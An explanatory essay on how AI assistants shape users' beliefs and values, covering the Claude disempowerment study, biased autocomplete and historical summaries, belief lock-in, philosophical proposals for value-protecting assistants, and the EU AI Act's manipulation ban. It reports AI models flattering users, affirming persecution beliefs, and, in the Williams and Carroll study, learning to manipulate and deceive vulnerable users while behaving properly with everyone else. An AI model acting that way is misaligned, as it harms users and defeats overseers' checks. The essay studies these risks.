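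Warnings somewhat protect people from being persuaded by chatbots. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a little training also protects people. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was correcting mistakes, so making people suspicious of it helped preserve those mistakes. People need to know which claims to distrust, which they can't learn from a general warning.

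The analysts' experiment shows that accuracy is not sufficient either. Each agent favoured an option picked at random, but had instructions not to distort the data and to abandon that option if the evidence went against it. Both options were reasonable, so nobody ended up in error. Yet 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes word for word, and only 15% said openly where the arguments came from. Afterwards, 52% thought of the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's. The random assignment had largely determined their choices, and the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others.

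The experiment did little harm, but a company that wanted a particular answer could use the same method, and each step would pass inspection. The analysts did not have the case for the other option, and they did not know that their agent had taken a side. An agent could provide both pieces of information in a few sentences, and the analysts would still be free to agree with it.

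## Influence during ordinary use of AI assistants

The analysts' agents took sides because researchers had told them to, but in ordinary use nobody asks an assistant to change its user's mind. It may still influence people when they ask it to explain a symptom, draft a message or say who was right in a quarrel. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week of December 2025. Sharma, who led the study, and McCain both worked at Anthropic, so the company was largely examining its own product.

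### What the Claude study measured

Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act in ways that don't fit those values. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her, without her noticing, into putting the economy before the environment when those aren't her priorities. If she is short of time, she could also ask it to write her public comment and end up sending one that doesn't express her view.

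Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these distortions. They used a small AI model to set aside conversations with little relevance, such as requests for computer code, which left 110,233 conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on all three measures. It also checked those with moderate or severe potential for signs that a distortion had actually happened.

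| What an assistant could distort | What counted as potential | Example of the severe level | Share of conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms questionable beliefs or makes things up | It tells a user he is right about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user hands moral judgements over to it | A user says she trusts only its ethical guidance | None found |
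| Actions | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values | A user lets it make many decisions in several parts of his life | 0.018% |

Suppose a student tells an assistant that she wants to study art but her parents want her to study engineering. If the assistant answers that her parents are right because art leads to unemployment, the exchange gets a moderate rating on value judgements under the guidelines, even if she asked only once, because the decision is important and the answer is very confident. If the assistant instead helped her work out what mattered to her, the rating would be none.

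### How common the problems were

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for value judgements and for actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At the 0.076% rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

The subject of the conversation made a large difference. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with about 5% on health or on society and culture. The figure was under 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. Rates were also higher when users were in distress, had become attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Ruth's evening talks about her parents fall under relationships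 and lifestyle, the group with the highest rate.

When Claude's answers could have distorted a user's beliefs, Claude had usually agreed too readily and had seldom made things up. In some conversations, it agreed that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting the user. Users who received moral judgments from Claude had nearly always asked for them, for example by asking whether a partner was manipulating them, and they rarely disputed the answer.

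These percentages are less precise than they look. When the researchers compared Opus's ratings of 50 conversations with one person's, the two agreed exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. That is respectable, but severe cases are so rare that small errors matter. If Opus wrongly rated just one conversation in 2,000 as severe, such mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. In a test, the first filter also erred in the other direction, discarding about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

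Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the increase continued for several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A shift towards riskier subjects doesn't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave feedback may have changed, because as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people leave feedback to complain about them.

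### Regret and changed minds

The rates in the table amount to roughly 720 conversations with signs of actually distorted beliefs and 270 with signs of distorted actions. The people whose actions were distorted had typically sent a partner, a relative or someone they were attracted to a message that Claude drafted. They regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of the people with distorted beliefs expressed no regret and continued to hold those beliefs. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

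The absence of distorted value judgements is much less reassuring than it sounds, because a conversation counted only if the user adopted a moral view from Claude and then, in the same conversation, disowned it as a product of Claude's influence. Someone who regretted the view months later would not be counted, nor would anyone who never regretted it. A distorted belief could count without any regret. Raters can judge that no intelligence service is following a user, but they have no similar way to check whether a person should put their parents before strangers.

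The rating guidelines are meant to separate distortion from "legitimate value development". It counts as a good sign if the user pushes back, reaches a view that feels integrated with her other commitments, and says "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me". Bad signs include feeling "talked into" a position and resenting it later. These clues are sensible, and they would correctly classify a student who argued with the assistant for an hour and settled on art. But someone who says "you convinced me" may only be saying where she heard a good argument. A man whom the assistant talked out of revenge might also resent its good advice the next time he was angry.

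The guidelines would not count Ruth's change as distortion as long as she was glad of it, whatever made her glad. The study does not specify which of a person's values her judgements should match. If Ruth's judgement in December has to fit her January values, almost any change of values will look inauthentic, whereas almost none will if it has to fit her December values. Sharma and colleagues describe values as deep guiding principles that each person must discover for herself, which suggests that Ruth could be right or wrong about what she really values. That may be true, but a transcript won't show whether she is right. The study can identify occasions when people handed over their judgement, but it can distinguish a distorted judgement from a changed mind only if the person later says which it was.

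### Why people approved of these conversations

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, on all three measures. So did conversations in which someone had actually adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs of actually distorted actions or value judgements had below-average approval, but almost by definition, because the test for both included regret.

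Sharma and colleagues allow two interpretations of users' approval. Approval at the time may be a poor guide to what people would want in the long run, in which case developers should give it less weight in training. Or people may simply want to defer to someone else, and then an assistant that keeps handing decisions back denies them help they have always sought from doctors and older relatives. The researchers accept that deferring is not bad in itself, but they think it becomes a problem when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that don't fit the person's values.

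Each reading seems to fit some of the conversations. A man who gives a thumbs up when Claude tells him he is a prophet wants Claude to agree with him, and his approval is weak evidence that the conversation did him good. A woman who asks for the wording of an awkward message and gets it may have received what she wanted. Ratings can't show how many people are in each position, because each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody also asked the same users how they would have rated a more cautious answer, or what they thought of the advice six months later.

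### Training on approval

These ratings matter because developers train assistants partly on what people prefer. They commonly build a preference model to predict which of several answers people would choose, then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. If people prefer flattery, the assistant will learn to flatter them, even though nobody intended it to. In the hypothetical example of Alice, the assistant learned to soothe her in much the same way.

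Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested an extreme case by training language models directly on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive when this won approval. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who checked such a model with 20 randomly chosen users would have a 67% chance of missing the vulnerable ones. The experiment shows that this behavior can occur, but it doesn't measure how often it does, because the users were simulated and the researchers chose situations in which a model could exploit feedback.

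In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model that millions of people were using, within days because the update had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would reward an assistant for taking over people's judgement. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such answers, for instance by asking Claude what to do, and generated 32 answers to each. They then used the preference model to select the best answer from larger and larger samples. The share of selected answers that took over people's judgement barely changed as the samples grew, which suggests that the model neither favoured nor penalised them. The preference model was therefore less of a problem than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but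 it gave the assistant little reason to leave decisions to the user. However, the AI system that classified the answers was unreliable, and sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

### Slanted suggestions and summaries

An assistant can also influence people who don't want its opinion, through the wording it suggests. In an experiment published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, some wrote alone, while others had their sentences completed by an AI system that the researchers had biased towards one side. If someone began with "In my view", the system might complete the sentence with the claim that the death penalty violates the American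 constitution.

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that people who saw biased AI suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who did not. This difference, equivalent to about 12 points out of 100, included people who accepted none of the suggestions. The suggestions changed views more when they appeared as people wrote than when people read them as a fixed list. About three-quarters of those who had help from the AI called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

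Disclaimers like those on commercial chatbots did not protect people. According to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, warning participants beforehand or telling them about the bias afterwards made no difference either. Warnings worked better in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, but their participants were talking to a chatbot that openly disagreed with them. It may be easier to resist an opponent's argument than an AI's suggestion for finishing one's own sentence. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiment, now asks AI for help only after he has written down his own thoughts, which is a sensible way to protect how he forms his views without preventing him from changing them.

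The researchers chose the slant in the writing-assistant experiment, so it shows what a biased assistant can do, not how biased ordinary ones are. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested a slant that nobody had asked for. Its 1,912 US participants read summaries, from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o, of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and 1968 student protests calling for teaching on the history of ethnic minorities. The researchers told GPT-4o to write some summaries from a liberal or conservative viewpoint and the rest simply as a historian and teacher. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and their answers were scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

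| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative viewpoint | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no viewpoint requested | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal viewpoint | 3.67 |

The ordinary GPT-4o summaries shifted opinions away from the Wikipedia average by about half as much as the deliberately liberal summaries did. This effect was small and uncertain. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no statistically clear effect in any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each. The comparison also can't establish that GPT-4o was the slanted source, since Wikipedia's editors choose what to emphasise too. But the researchers found that GPT-4o tended to describe a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, though other models may differ.

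In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, one of the researchers says the effects are modest but could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is possible, but the experiment measured opinions only once, right after reading. In Kalla's study, eight weeks of secret arguments hardly changed people's views, so effects don't always accumulate with repetition.

Nobody in the history experiment learned anything false, and a human historian also has to decide what to emphasise. It would be odd to say that every reader of a history book has lost some autonomy. But people who read different historians get different slants, and can discover this by comparing what they read. If most people ask the same few models, they will tend to get the same slant and have fewer chances to notice it.

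### When assistants learn from the people they influence

Influence also runs from users to assistants, because models learn from what people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) presents a mathematical model of what could happen if AI systems absorb people's beliefs and people then absorb them back. The paper defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. In the model, people and an AI system are all trying to estimate something, and each takes account of what the other believes. Whether they find the right answer depends on the size of

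(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where N is the number of agents and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much the people and the AI trust each other. The researchers ran 15 simulations at each of three values. At 0.9, the group's belief moved towards the truth. At 1.0 it still did, but the group became overconfident. At 1.1, it settled on a false answer every time.

Roughly, the expression measures how strongly a belief comes back to the group after passing through the AI. At 0.9, a piece of evidence counts once, then returns with a weight of 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, for a total of ten times its proper weight. At 1.1, each return has more weight than the last, so the group grows more and more certain of whatever it happened to think early on, and new evidence can no longer correct it.

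With 101 agents, the threshold of 1 is reached when both levels of trust are 0.1. With about a million agents, levels of 0.001 are enough. Taken literally, the model would put almost any popular assistant past the threshold, which is a reason to doubt that trust works so simply in practice. Some experimental evidence supports one half of the loop. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves.

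The model concerns beliefs that are true or false, but an assistant could feed people's values back to them in a similar way. The Claude study would mostly miss this, because under its guidelines an assistant does not distort a value judgement by merely agreeing with a moral judgement the user has already made. Its figures would therefore probably not include an assistant that kept Ruth giving by telling her every evening that she was right.

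*The Lock-in Hypothesis* proposes loss of diversity in a group's beliefs as an observable sign of lock-in. This could be a useful warning, but views also converge when many people accept the same good argument, as happened when public opinion turned against slavery. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether people could still change their minds if given a good argument for the other side.

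## Proposals for an AI that protects its user's values

Some people will ask an AI assistant to shield them from opposing arguments. Suppose two sisters, Marta and Irene, grew up in the same strict church. Marta still belongs to it and hopes she always will. Irene left two years ago after a long struggle and is glad she did. Each has an AI assistant that sorts her messages, chooses her news and answers her questions. Marta asks hers to filter out arguments against the church, and Irene asks hers to filter out arguments that she was wrong to leave.

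An assistant that followed its users' current preferences would agree to both sisters' requests. Many people would be tempted to agree to only one, depending on what they think of the church. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed that an assistant serve or protect something other than current preferences. The sisters are a useful test of these proposals because their requests differ little except in the view each wants to keep.

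### An adviser for the person one wants to become

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, considers an AI adviser that helps people live better by their own standards. He contrasts it with an adviser with a built-in creed, such as utilitarianism or Calvinism, which few people would choose unless they already leaned towards that creed. The personal adviser would learn about its user from interviews, questionnaires and perhaps records of her behaviour. It would then model both the user as she is and the person she wishes to be, and give advice meant to narrow the gap.

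In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian is staying with a generous host who offers her meat, and she asks the adviser whether to eat it. The adviser reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian again. She answers that this is not who she wants to be. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her values, or she may still hold them and be denying it because she wants the meat. Saying she never cared about vegetarianism would suggest a misunderstanding, and saying she no longer cares would suggest a change, but she could say either as an excuse.

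Lang calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" and preserve the values its user started with, but then it will resist real changes in them. Or it can "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever she says she values now, but then it will treat every lapse as a new ideal.

Aiming at the person Marta wishes to be does not solve the problem, because that ideal is an unreliable standard. She may want to be both devout and open-minded without having thought about how the two fit together. Her picture of a devout life may be a romantic one from a book about saints she read when she was twelve, and it may leave out most of the situations in which she needs advice. People's ideals also change as they pursue them, sometimes because they find an ideal less attractive once they know it better.

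### Reasoning with the user

Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user work out together what has changed. Suppose a man has told his adviser that he is a utilitarian. The adviser suggests that he give away much of his money, and he replies that utilitarianism is too demanding. The adviser might ask whether he ever really believed in it, how he felt when he read the suggestion, and whether other ideals once seemed too demanding before he managed to live up to them. It then decides whether to revise its models of him.

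The user has to prove only that his values have changed, not that the new ones are right. The more sudden, large and unexplained the change, the more explanation the adviser asks for. The adviser has to give reasons for its doubts too. It cannot veto his decision, but it can decline to update its models of him until he has supported his claim. If the evidence is unclear, it should leave the models unchanged and wait.

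This is better than either extreme, and roughly what a good friend would do. It takes the person's earlier values into account without treating them as final. But waiting favors the old ideal, because the adviser keeps advising by it in the meantime. Lang accepts that people sometimes cannot explain why their values have changed. The adviser may therefore stay fixed on the old values of someone who cannot explain the change, while a more articulate person can persuade it to update.

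The signs Lang suggests are also unreliable. He thinks that feeling one has betrayed one's integrity is evidence of weakness of will, and that feeling estranged from an old ideal is evidence of real change. Suppose 80% of people who abandon an ideal out of weakness feel guilty, but so do 60% of people who sincerely leave a strict church, because the church taught them that leaving is a betrayal. If the adviser starts out undecided, Irene's guilt should raise its estimate that she left out of weakness only from 50% to 57%. Lang grants that such evidence can mislead, citing Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty about helping Jim escape slavery even though he is right to help him.

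A user who has to defend her change of heart would also face a strong opponent, since AI systems have already moved people's opinions more than champion debaters could. She might give in because she ran out of answers. Lang recognises that people may believe false things an adviser tells them about themselves, and then make them true by believing them. He proposes that advisers exert little influence by default, and points out that advertisers, friends and family influence people anyway. But the assistant, unlike an advertiser, also keeps the record of who the user wants to be. Ruth's assistant would have to judge whether her December views were really hers after helping to produce them.

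Lang's adviser would ask both sisters the same questions. If Marta wants a faith that can withstand doubt, the filter works against her own ideal, and the adviser should tell her so. If she wants peace of mind, she has a better case for the filter. The sisters' positions still differ because only Irene, who changed, has to explain her choice. If her adviser accepted her departure two years ago, it will treat her request much as Marta's adviser treats hers. If it is still waiting for a better explanation, it will see the filter as a way of hiding from the person she really wants to be.

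### What an idealised self would want

An assistant could rely less on Marta's picture of herself by serving her idealised preferences, meaning those of a better-informed and more reflective Marta. Several philosophers have used such an idealised self to define what is good for someone or what she has reason to do.

In the 1980s Peter Railton imagined a traveller named Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all the facts would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and for Railton this makes clear fluids good for him even though he does not want them. Michael Smith stressed that this ideal self gives advice rather than setting an example. He discussed a squash player who has just lost badly and wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If the player were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands.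 But he is so angry that he would probably hit his opponent if he went near him, so his ideal self would advise him to leave.

The same distinction complicates Marta's request. A fully informed Marta might no longer believe, yet still advise her present self to keep the filter because losing her faith now would end her marriage and most of her friendships. Or she might still believe, and advise her present self to hear the objections so that they stop frightening her. An assistant therefore can't decide whether to keep the filter just by predicting what Marta would believe if she heard everything.

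The assistant also can't make that prediction without taking sides. A fully informed Marta would know whether the church's teachings are true, but the assistant doesn't, so it would have to use its own estimate or its developers'. If it thought the teachings false, it would predict that an informed Marta would leave and an informed Irene would stay away. It might then conclude that Marta needs to hear the objections and that Irene can safely do without the replies to them. If it thought the teachings true, it would do the reverse. Applying the same rule to both sisters would therefore favour whichever one the assistant agrees with.

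David Sobel raised a different problem in the 1990s. To compare possible lives fairly, an ideal adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives feel as they do only to people who have not known the others. Sobel's example was an Amish person who knows little of the wider society, whose life would feel different to someone who had also tried a dozen other ways of living. Similarly, if part of what Marta values in her faith is that she has never seriously doubted it, an adviser who has doubted it cannot experience that part. Having the adviser live each life in turn and forget it before the next would not clearly help, since the adviser would then have to compare the lives using memories that had been suppressed.

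Sobel also thought that the ideal self might be too superior to the actual one to advise her well. It might regard an ordinary human life as most people regard life after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. Connie Rosati argued more generally that absorbing so much information would change a person's character and concerns. Marta could then reasonably ask why she should accept the judgement of someone whose outlook she neither shares nor admires. Railton and Smith can reply that the adviser is supposed to care about the actual person. Such an adviser wouldn't hold her in contempt, but might still not understand what it would be like to want what she wants.

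In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for humanity as a whole, called coherent extrapolated volition. An AI system would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. It would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky meant this as a goal for an extremely powerful system, not one that sorts messages. If the sisters' extrapolated wishes about the church stayed opposed, the system would have no mandate to favour either, so it would treat them evenly but leave both requests unanswered. Irene might also object to the condition about growing up together, since she had to get away from the people she grew up with before she could think freely.

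### Choosing between ideal selves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's best guess about what makes things valuable was once something like this. In *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021), he explains why he came to doubt it. He imagines a version of himself with full information, which he thinks would need a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons it cannot explain to him, and says that making a field of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether it has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

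The same doubt arises with a single book. Carlsmith supposes that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. After reading it he would think it had opened his eyes, but now he thinks it would brainwash him. Knowing that it would convert him doesn't tell him whether his ideal self should have read it. Marta could have the same doubt about a former member's memoir, and Irene about a letter from her old pastor.

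To answer, one needs a procedure for turning an actual person into an ideal one, and Carlsmith examines three ways of choosing it:

- **Choose it without consulting the person's attitudes.** Full information is the obvious candidate. But information doesn't tell someone how to weigh conflicting values, so designers have to add things such as empathy or calm, and each addition is itself a value judgement.
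- **Use the procedure the person favours now.** But people disagree with themselves about how to reflect, and may be mistaken about it. Marta may favour praying with her pastor, and Irene may favour never speaking to him.
- **Use the procedure her ideal self would favour.** This is circular, because one first has to know which ideal self to ask. Asking only that a procedure approve itself excludes very little, since indoctrination can leave people convinced that indoctrination is how one learns to see clearly.

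Smith hoped that fully rational people would all want the same things, in which case the choice of procedure would matter much less. Carlsmith considers this possible but sees little reason to count on it, because the order in which people learn things may affect what they end up wanting. Ten books can be read in 3,628,800 different orders, and if the first book changes how Marta responds to the rest, reading all ten doesn't guarantee any particular result. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, likewise argues that these theories generate too many ideal selves to give an actual person definite guidance.

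Carlsmith thinks ideal selves have some use. Most of the plausible ones may agree about some things, and he doubts, for example, that any of his would want to spend their lives eating bricks. But he treats them as advisers he can follow or ignore, and thinks that people partly create their values by making such choices. A friend worried that his own ideal self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self and the process that produced it.

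This is more helpful to Marta than to her assistant, which can't create her values for her. The assistant could tell her what it expects she would think after reading everything and let her choose, but being told that she would probably stop believing might shake her faith. The limited agreement between ideal selves is more useful. The sisters' many possible ideal selves may never agree about the church, but most would probably want a filter that the actual sister can switch off, since this has few drawbacks and allows for mistakes.

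### Protecting reflection from competition

People's ideal selves are usually imagined reflecting without anyone trying to recruit them, but real people rarely get to do this. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed separating deliberation from competition. By deliberation he means thinking about what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. It favours ideas that spread well over ideas that people would accept after careful thought.

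Christiano proposes letting trustworthy AI systems compete on people's behalf. The systems would earn money for their users and keep them safe while the users took as long as they needed to work out what they wanted. If this worked, the users' conclusions would not depend on who was ahead in the competition. People could in theory stop competing while they thought, but everyone would have to stop, including those who were winning.

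Christiano acknowledges that persuasion is a difficult case because it is part of both deliberation and competition. People need to hear good arguments from those who believe them, and contact with others helps keep them sane. But in the same conversations, everyone has a motive to leave out inconvenient facts and play on fears. People could reflect separately for a while and meet again later, but they would not learn from each other in the meantime. They could also agree not to use certain kinds of manipulation, but Christiano doubts that there is a clean solution.

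His proposal suggests that the sisters' assistants should filter messages by whether they apply pressure, not by what they conclude. Marta's assistant would block a campaign group's advertisements but let through Irene's honest account of why she left the church. Irene's would block the church's recruiters but let through a thoughtful letter from an old friend who stayed. The same rule could still affect the sisters differently. Suppose each receives 50 messages a month about religion. Forty of Irene's come from a church drive to win back former members, and five of Marta's come from groups that campaign against the church. The rule would remove 80% of Irene's messages and 10% of Marta's. That seems fair if the recruiters really are applying pressure, but an assistant would often struggle to tell. A letter in which their mother begs Irene to come home may be both a sincere argument and an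 attempt to make her feel guilty.

Shielding people from competition could also entrench their mistakes. Christiano raises this objection himself and finds removing competition a little frightening. He imagines a community whose bad reasoning habits lead it to factual errors and absurd goals. Normally it would lose ground to people with more accurate beliefs. If AI systems keep its members rich and safe whatever they think, the only remedy may be to wait for them to recognize their mistakes. Marta's church could be such a community, and so could an online forum for former members where Irene spends her evenings. Without outside tests, a group's standards of evidence could drift arbitrarily.

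Competition is a crude remedy because a church can also keep its members by threatening those who leave. Christiano would still accept shielding on balance, but leans towards limiting some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible. Marta could then have a filter, but perhaps only one that she could cancel later.

Whether an assistant protects its user by following her instructions also depends on where those instructions came from. If Marta's pastor told every member of the church to install the filter, her assistant would be enforcing the kind of pressure it was meant to block.

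### Causing change and preventing it

Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, starts from the claim that human values are malleable and describes two opposite risks from AI. An AI system could cause illegitimate changes in people's values or prevent legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* likewise describes the task as ensuring that AI systems do neither, in individuals or in society.

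Ammann illustrates the first risk with recommender systems, which can change the tastes they are supposed to predict. For the second, she suggests that people may stop examining their values once someone has spelled them out too precisely. If an adviser recorded Marta's devotion as the number of services she attends each month, she might start trying to raise that number and stop wondering what devotion requires. Lang's adviser keeps an explicit model of the person its user wants to be, so it could have this effect even if it never told the user what to value.

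Ammann judges whether a value change is legitimate by how it comes about, not by whether the new values are good. She illustrates this with people who come to love jazz. Daniel works at appreciating it, much as Callard's music student does, and could stop whenever he liked. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley's video app keeps recommending jazz until he is obsessed with it. Ammann's main criterion is how far the person determines the process herself, including whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel's change does well by this criterion, Elsa's does badly, and Finley's falls somewhere between. Ammann offers the criterion as a starting point and accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees.

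For the sisters, this means asking who wanted each filter and whether its user can remove it. If Marta chose hers freely and can switch it off, it resembles other ways people protect a commitment. If her pastor insisted on it, or can see whether she has turned it off, it may prevent a change she has a right to make. The same tests apply to Irene, whose filter might protect her from pressure to go back but might also keep her from returning for good reasons.

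An off switch is not quite enough, however, because if the filter works perfectly, Marta will never come across an argument that gives her a reason to turn it off. Her assistant could reduce this problem by telling her each month how many items it had withheld and on what subjects, and by occasionally asking whether she still wanted the filter. This would keep her able to change her views without pushing her to. Irene's assistant could do the same.

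The criterion is also too strict for some changes that people would welcome. A person crossing a rope bridge may be safer if she can't stop in the middle, and someone giving up alcohol may want a clinic that won't let him leave on the third day. Ammann acknowledges this but keeps the criterion. It would even forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the button somehow secured a legitimate process for each of them. She thinks that giving up on legitimacy would risk something much worse. The criterion is reasonable as a limit on what an AI system may do to people who have not asked to be changed, but it is less convincing for the man at the clinic, who chose to be kept there.

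A harder problem is deciding which of the user's existing values to protect. Irene decided to leave the church, whereas Marta's parents raised her in it and she never decided to join. If only self-determined values deserve protection, the assistant should protect Irene's departure and treat Marta's faith with suspicion. Ammann acknowledges that powerful people have shaped many existing values for their own ends. But an assistant that gave less protection to every inherited value would fully protect very few values, perhaps not even Ruth's generosity.

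## Laws and developers' rules on manipulation

Most of the proposals for Marta's and Irene's assistants have not been put into practice, but some rules on manipulation already apply to today's assistants. Such a rule could protect a person's present views, the way she forms her views, or only her freedom from harm. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI is meant to protect how people make decisions, but it applies only when serious harm is likely.

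### The European prohibition

Article 5(1) of the EU's AI Act prohibits two kinds of influence. Point (a) concerns manipulative methods, and point (b) concerns people who are especially easy to exploit. A provider or professional user of an AI system breaks the law only if the system meets every condition in a column:

| Condition | Point (a) | Point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
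| Behaviour | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially | The same |
| Judgement | The technique appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision, and so leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | No separate condition |
| Harm | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group follows or is reasonably likely | Significant harm to that person or another person follows or is reasonably likely |

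The European Commission explained how it understands these conditions in its February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines.

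Suppose Ruth's assistant never lied to her or pressured her. It was warm and attentive, and over the year it asked far more about her parents than about the families who need mosquito nets. Its developers had trained it to keep people talking, and these questions kept Ruth talking. By December she cared less about strangers and cancelled the transfer.

An authority could plausibly find a prohibited technique here. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which draws attention to some things so that people overlook others. The Commission also counts hidden influence on how people form values and opinions. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, calls that criterion highly subjective and expects it to be difficult to apply. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, and the Commission recognises that a system can learn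 manipulative techniques by exploiting the human feedback used to train it. But the ban does not cover manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider took appropriate precautions. Ruth's developers would probably say that asking about someone's parents is ordinary conversation.

The next two conditions are about behaviour and decisions. If Ruth had come to care less about strangers but kept giving out of habit, the assistant would not have distorted any decision. Since she did cancel, an authority would have to ask whether the assistant had substantially reduced her ability to make an informed choice. The Commission thinks an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Ruth probably did not know the last of these.

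It would be hard to show that Ruth would not have cancelled anyway. But the authority need only show that the technique was likely to have such an effect. It usually considers the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but can consider an individual when the influence is highly personalised. Suppose the company had randomly assigned donors to two versions of the assistant, and after a year 6% of those using the version trained to keep them talking had cancelled, compared with 2% of those using the other. The training would then account for about two-thirds of the cancellations in the first group. That would be good evidence of the product's effect on donors, but it could not show whether Ruth was one of those affected.

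### Why harm is the main obstacle

The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, but not changed values, and Ruth is glad to have another fifth of her salary to spend. The slow pace of the change would not by itself protect the company, since the Act's *Recital 29* includes harms that accumulate over time. The law also counts harm to other people, so one could argue that the families who no longer get nets are victims. But Ruth was always free to stop giving, and an authority that interprets the ban narrowly would be unlikely to accept that argument.

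Suppose the assistant had used the same methods to make Ruth more generous, until she gave away her rent money. It would have interfered just as much with how she formed her values, but the ban would be much more likely to apply because the financial harm would be easy to show.

Manipulation alone is not enough for the ban to apply, as one of the Commission's examples shows. In it, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier life and get them to stop smoking. The Commission considers the discomfort of quitting temporary and outweighed by the benefits, so the ban does not apply.

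It makes sense to require harm, because otherwise authorities would have to decide which changes of values were authentic, and a government might be tempted to investigate assistants that led people towards views it disliked. But the requirement also means that a chatbot can pleasantly change what someone lives for without breaking this rule, as long as her health and finances do not suffer.

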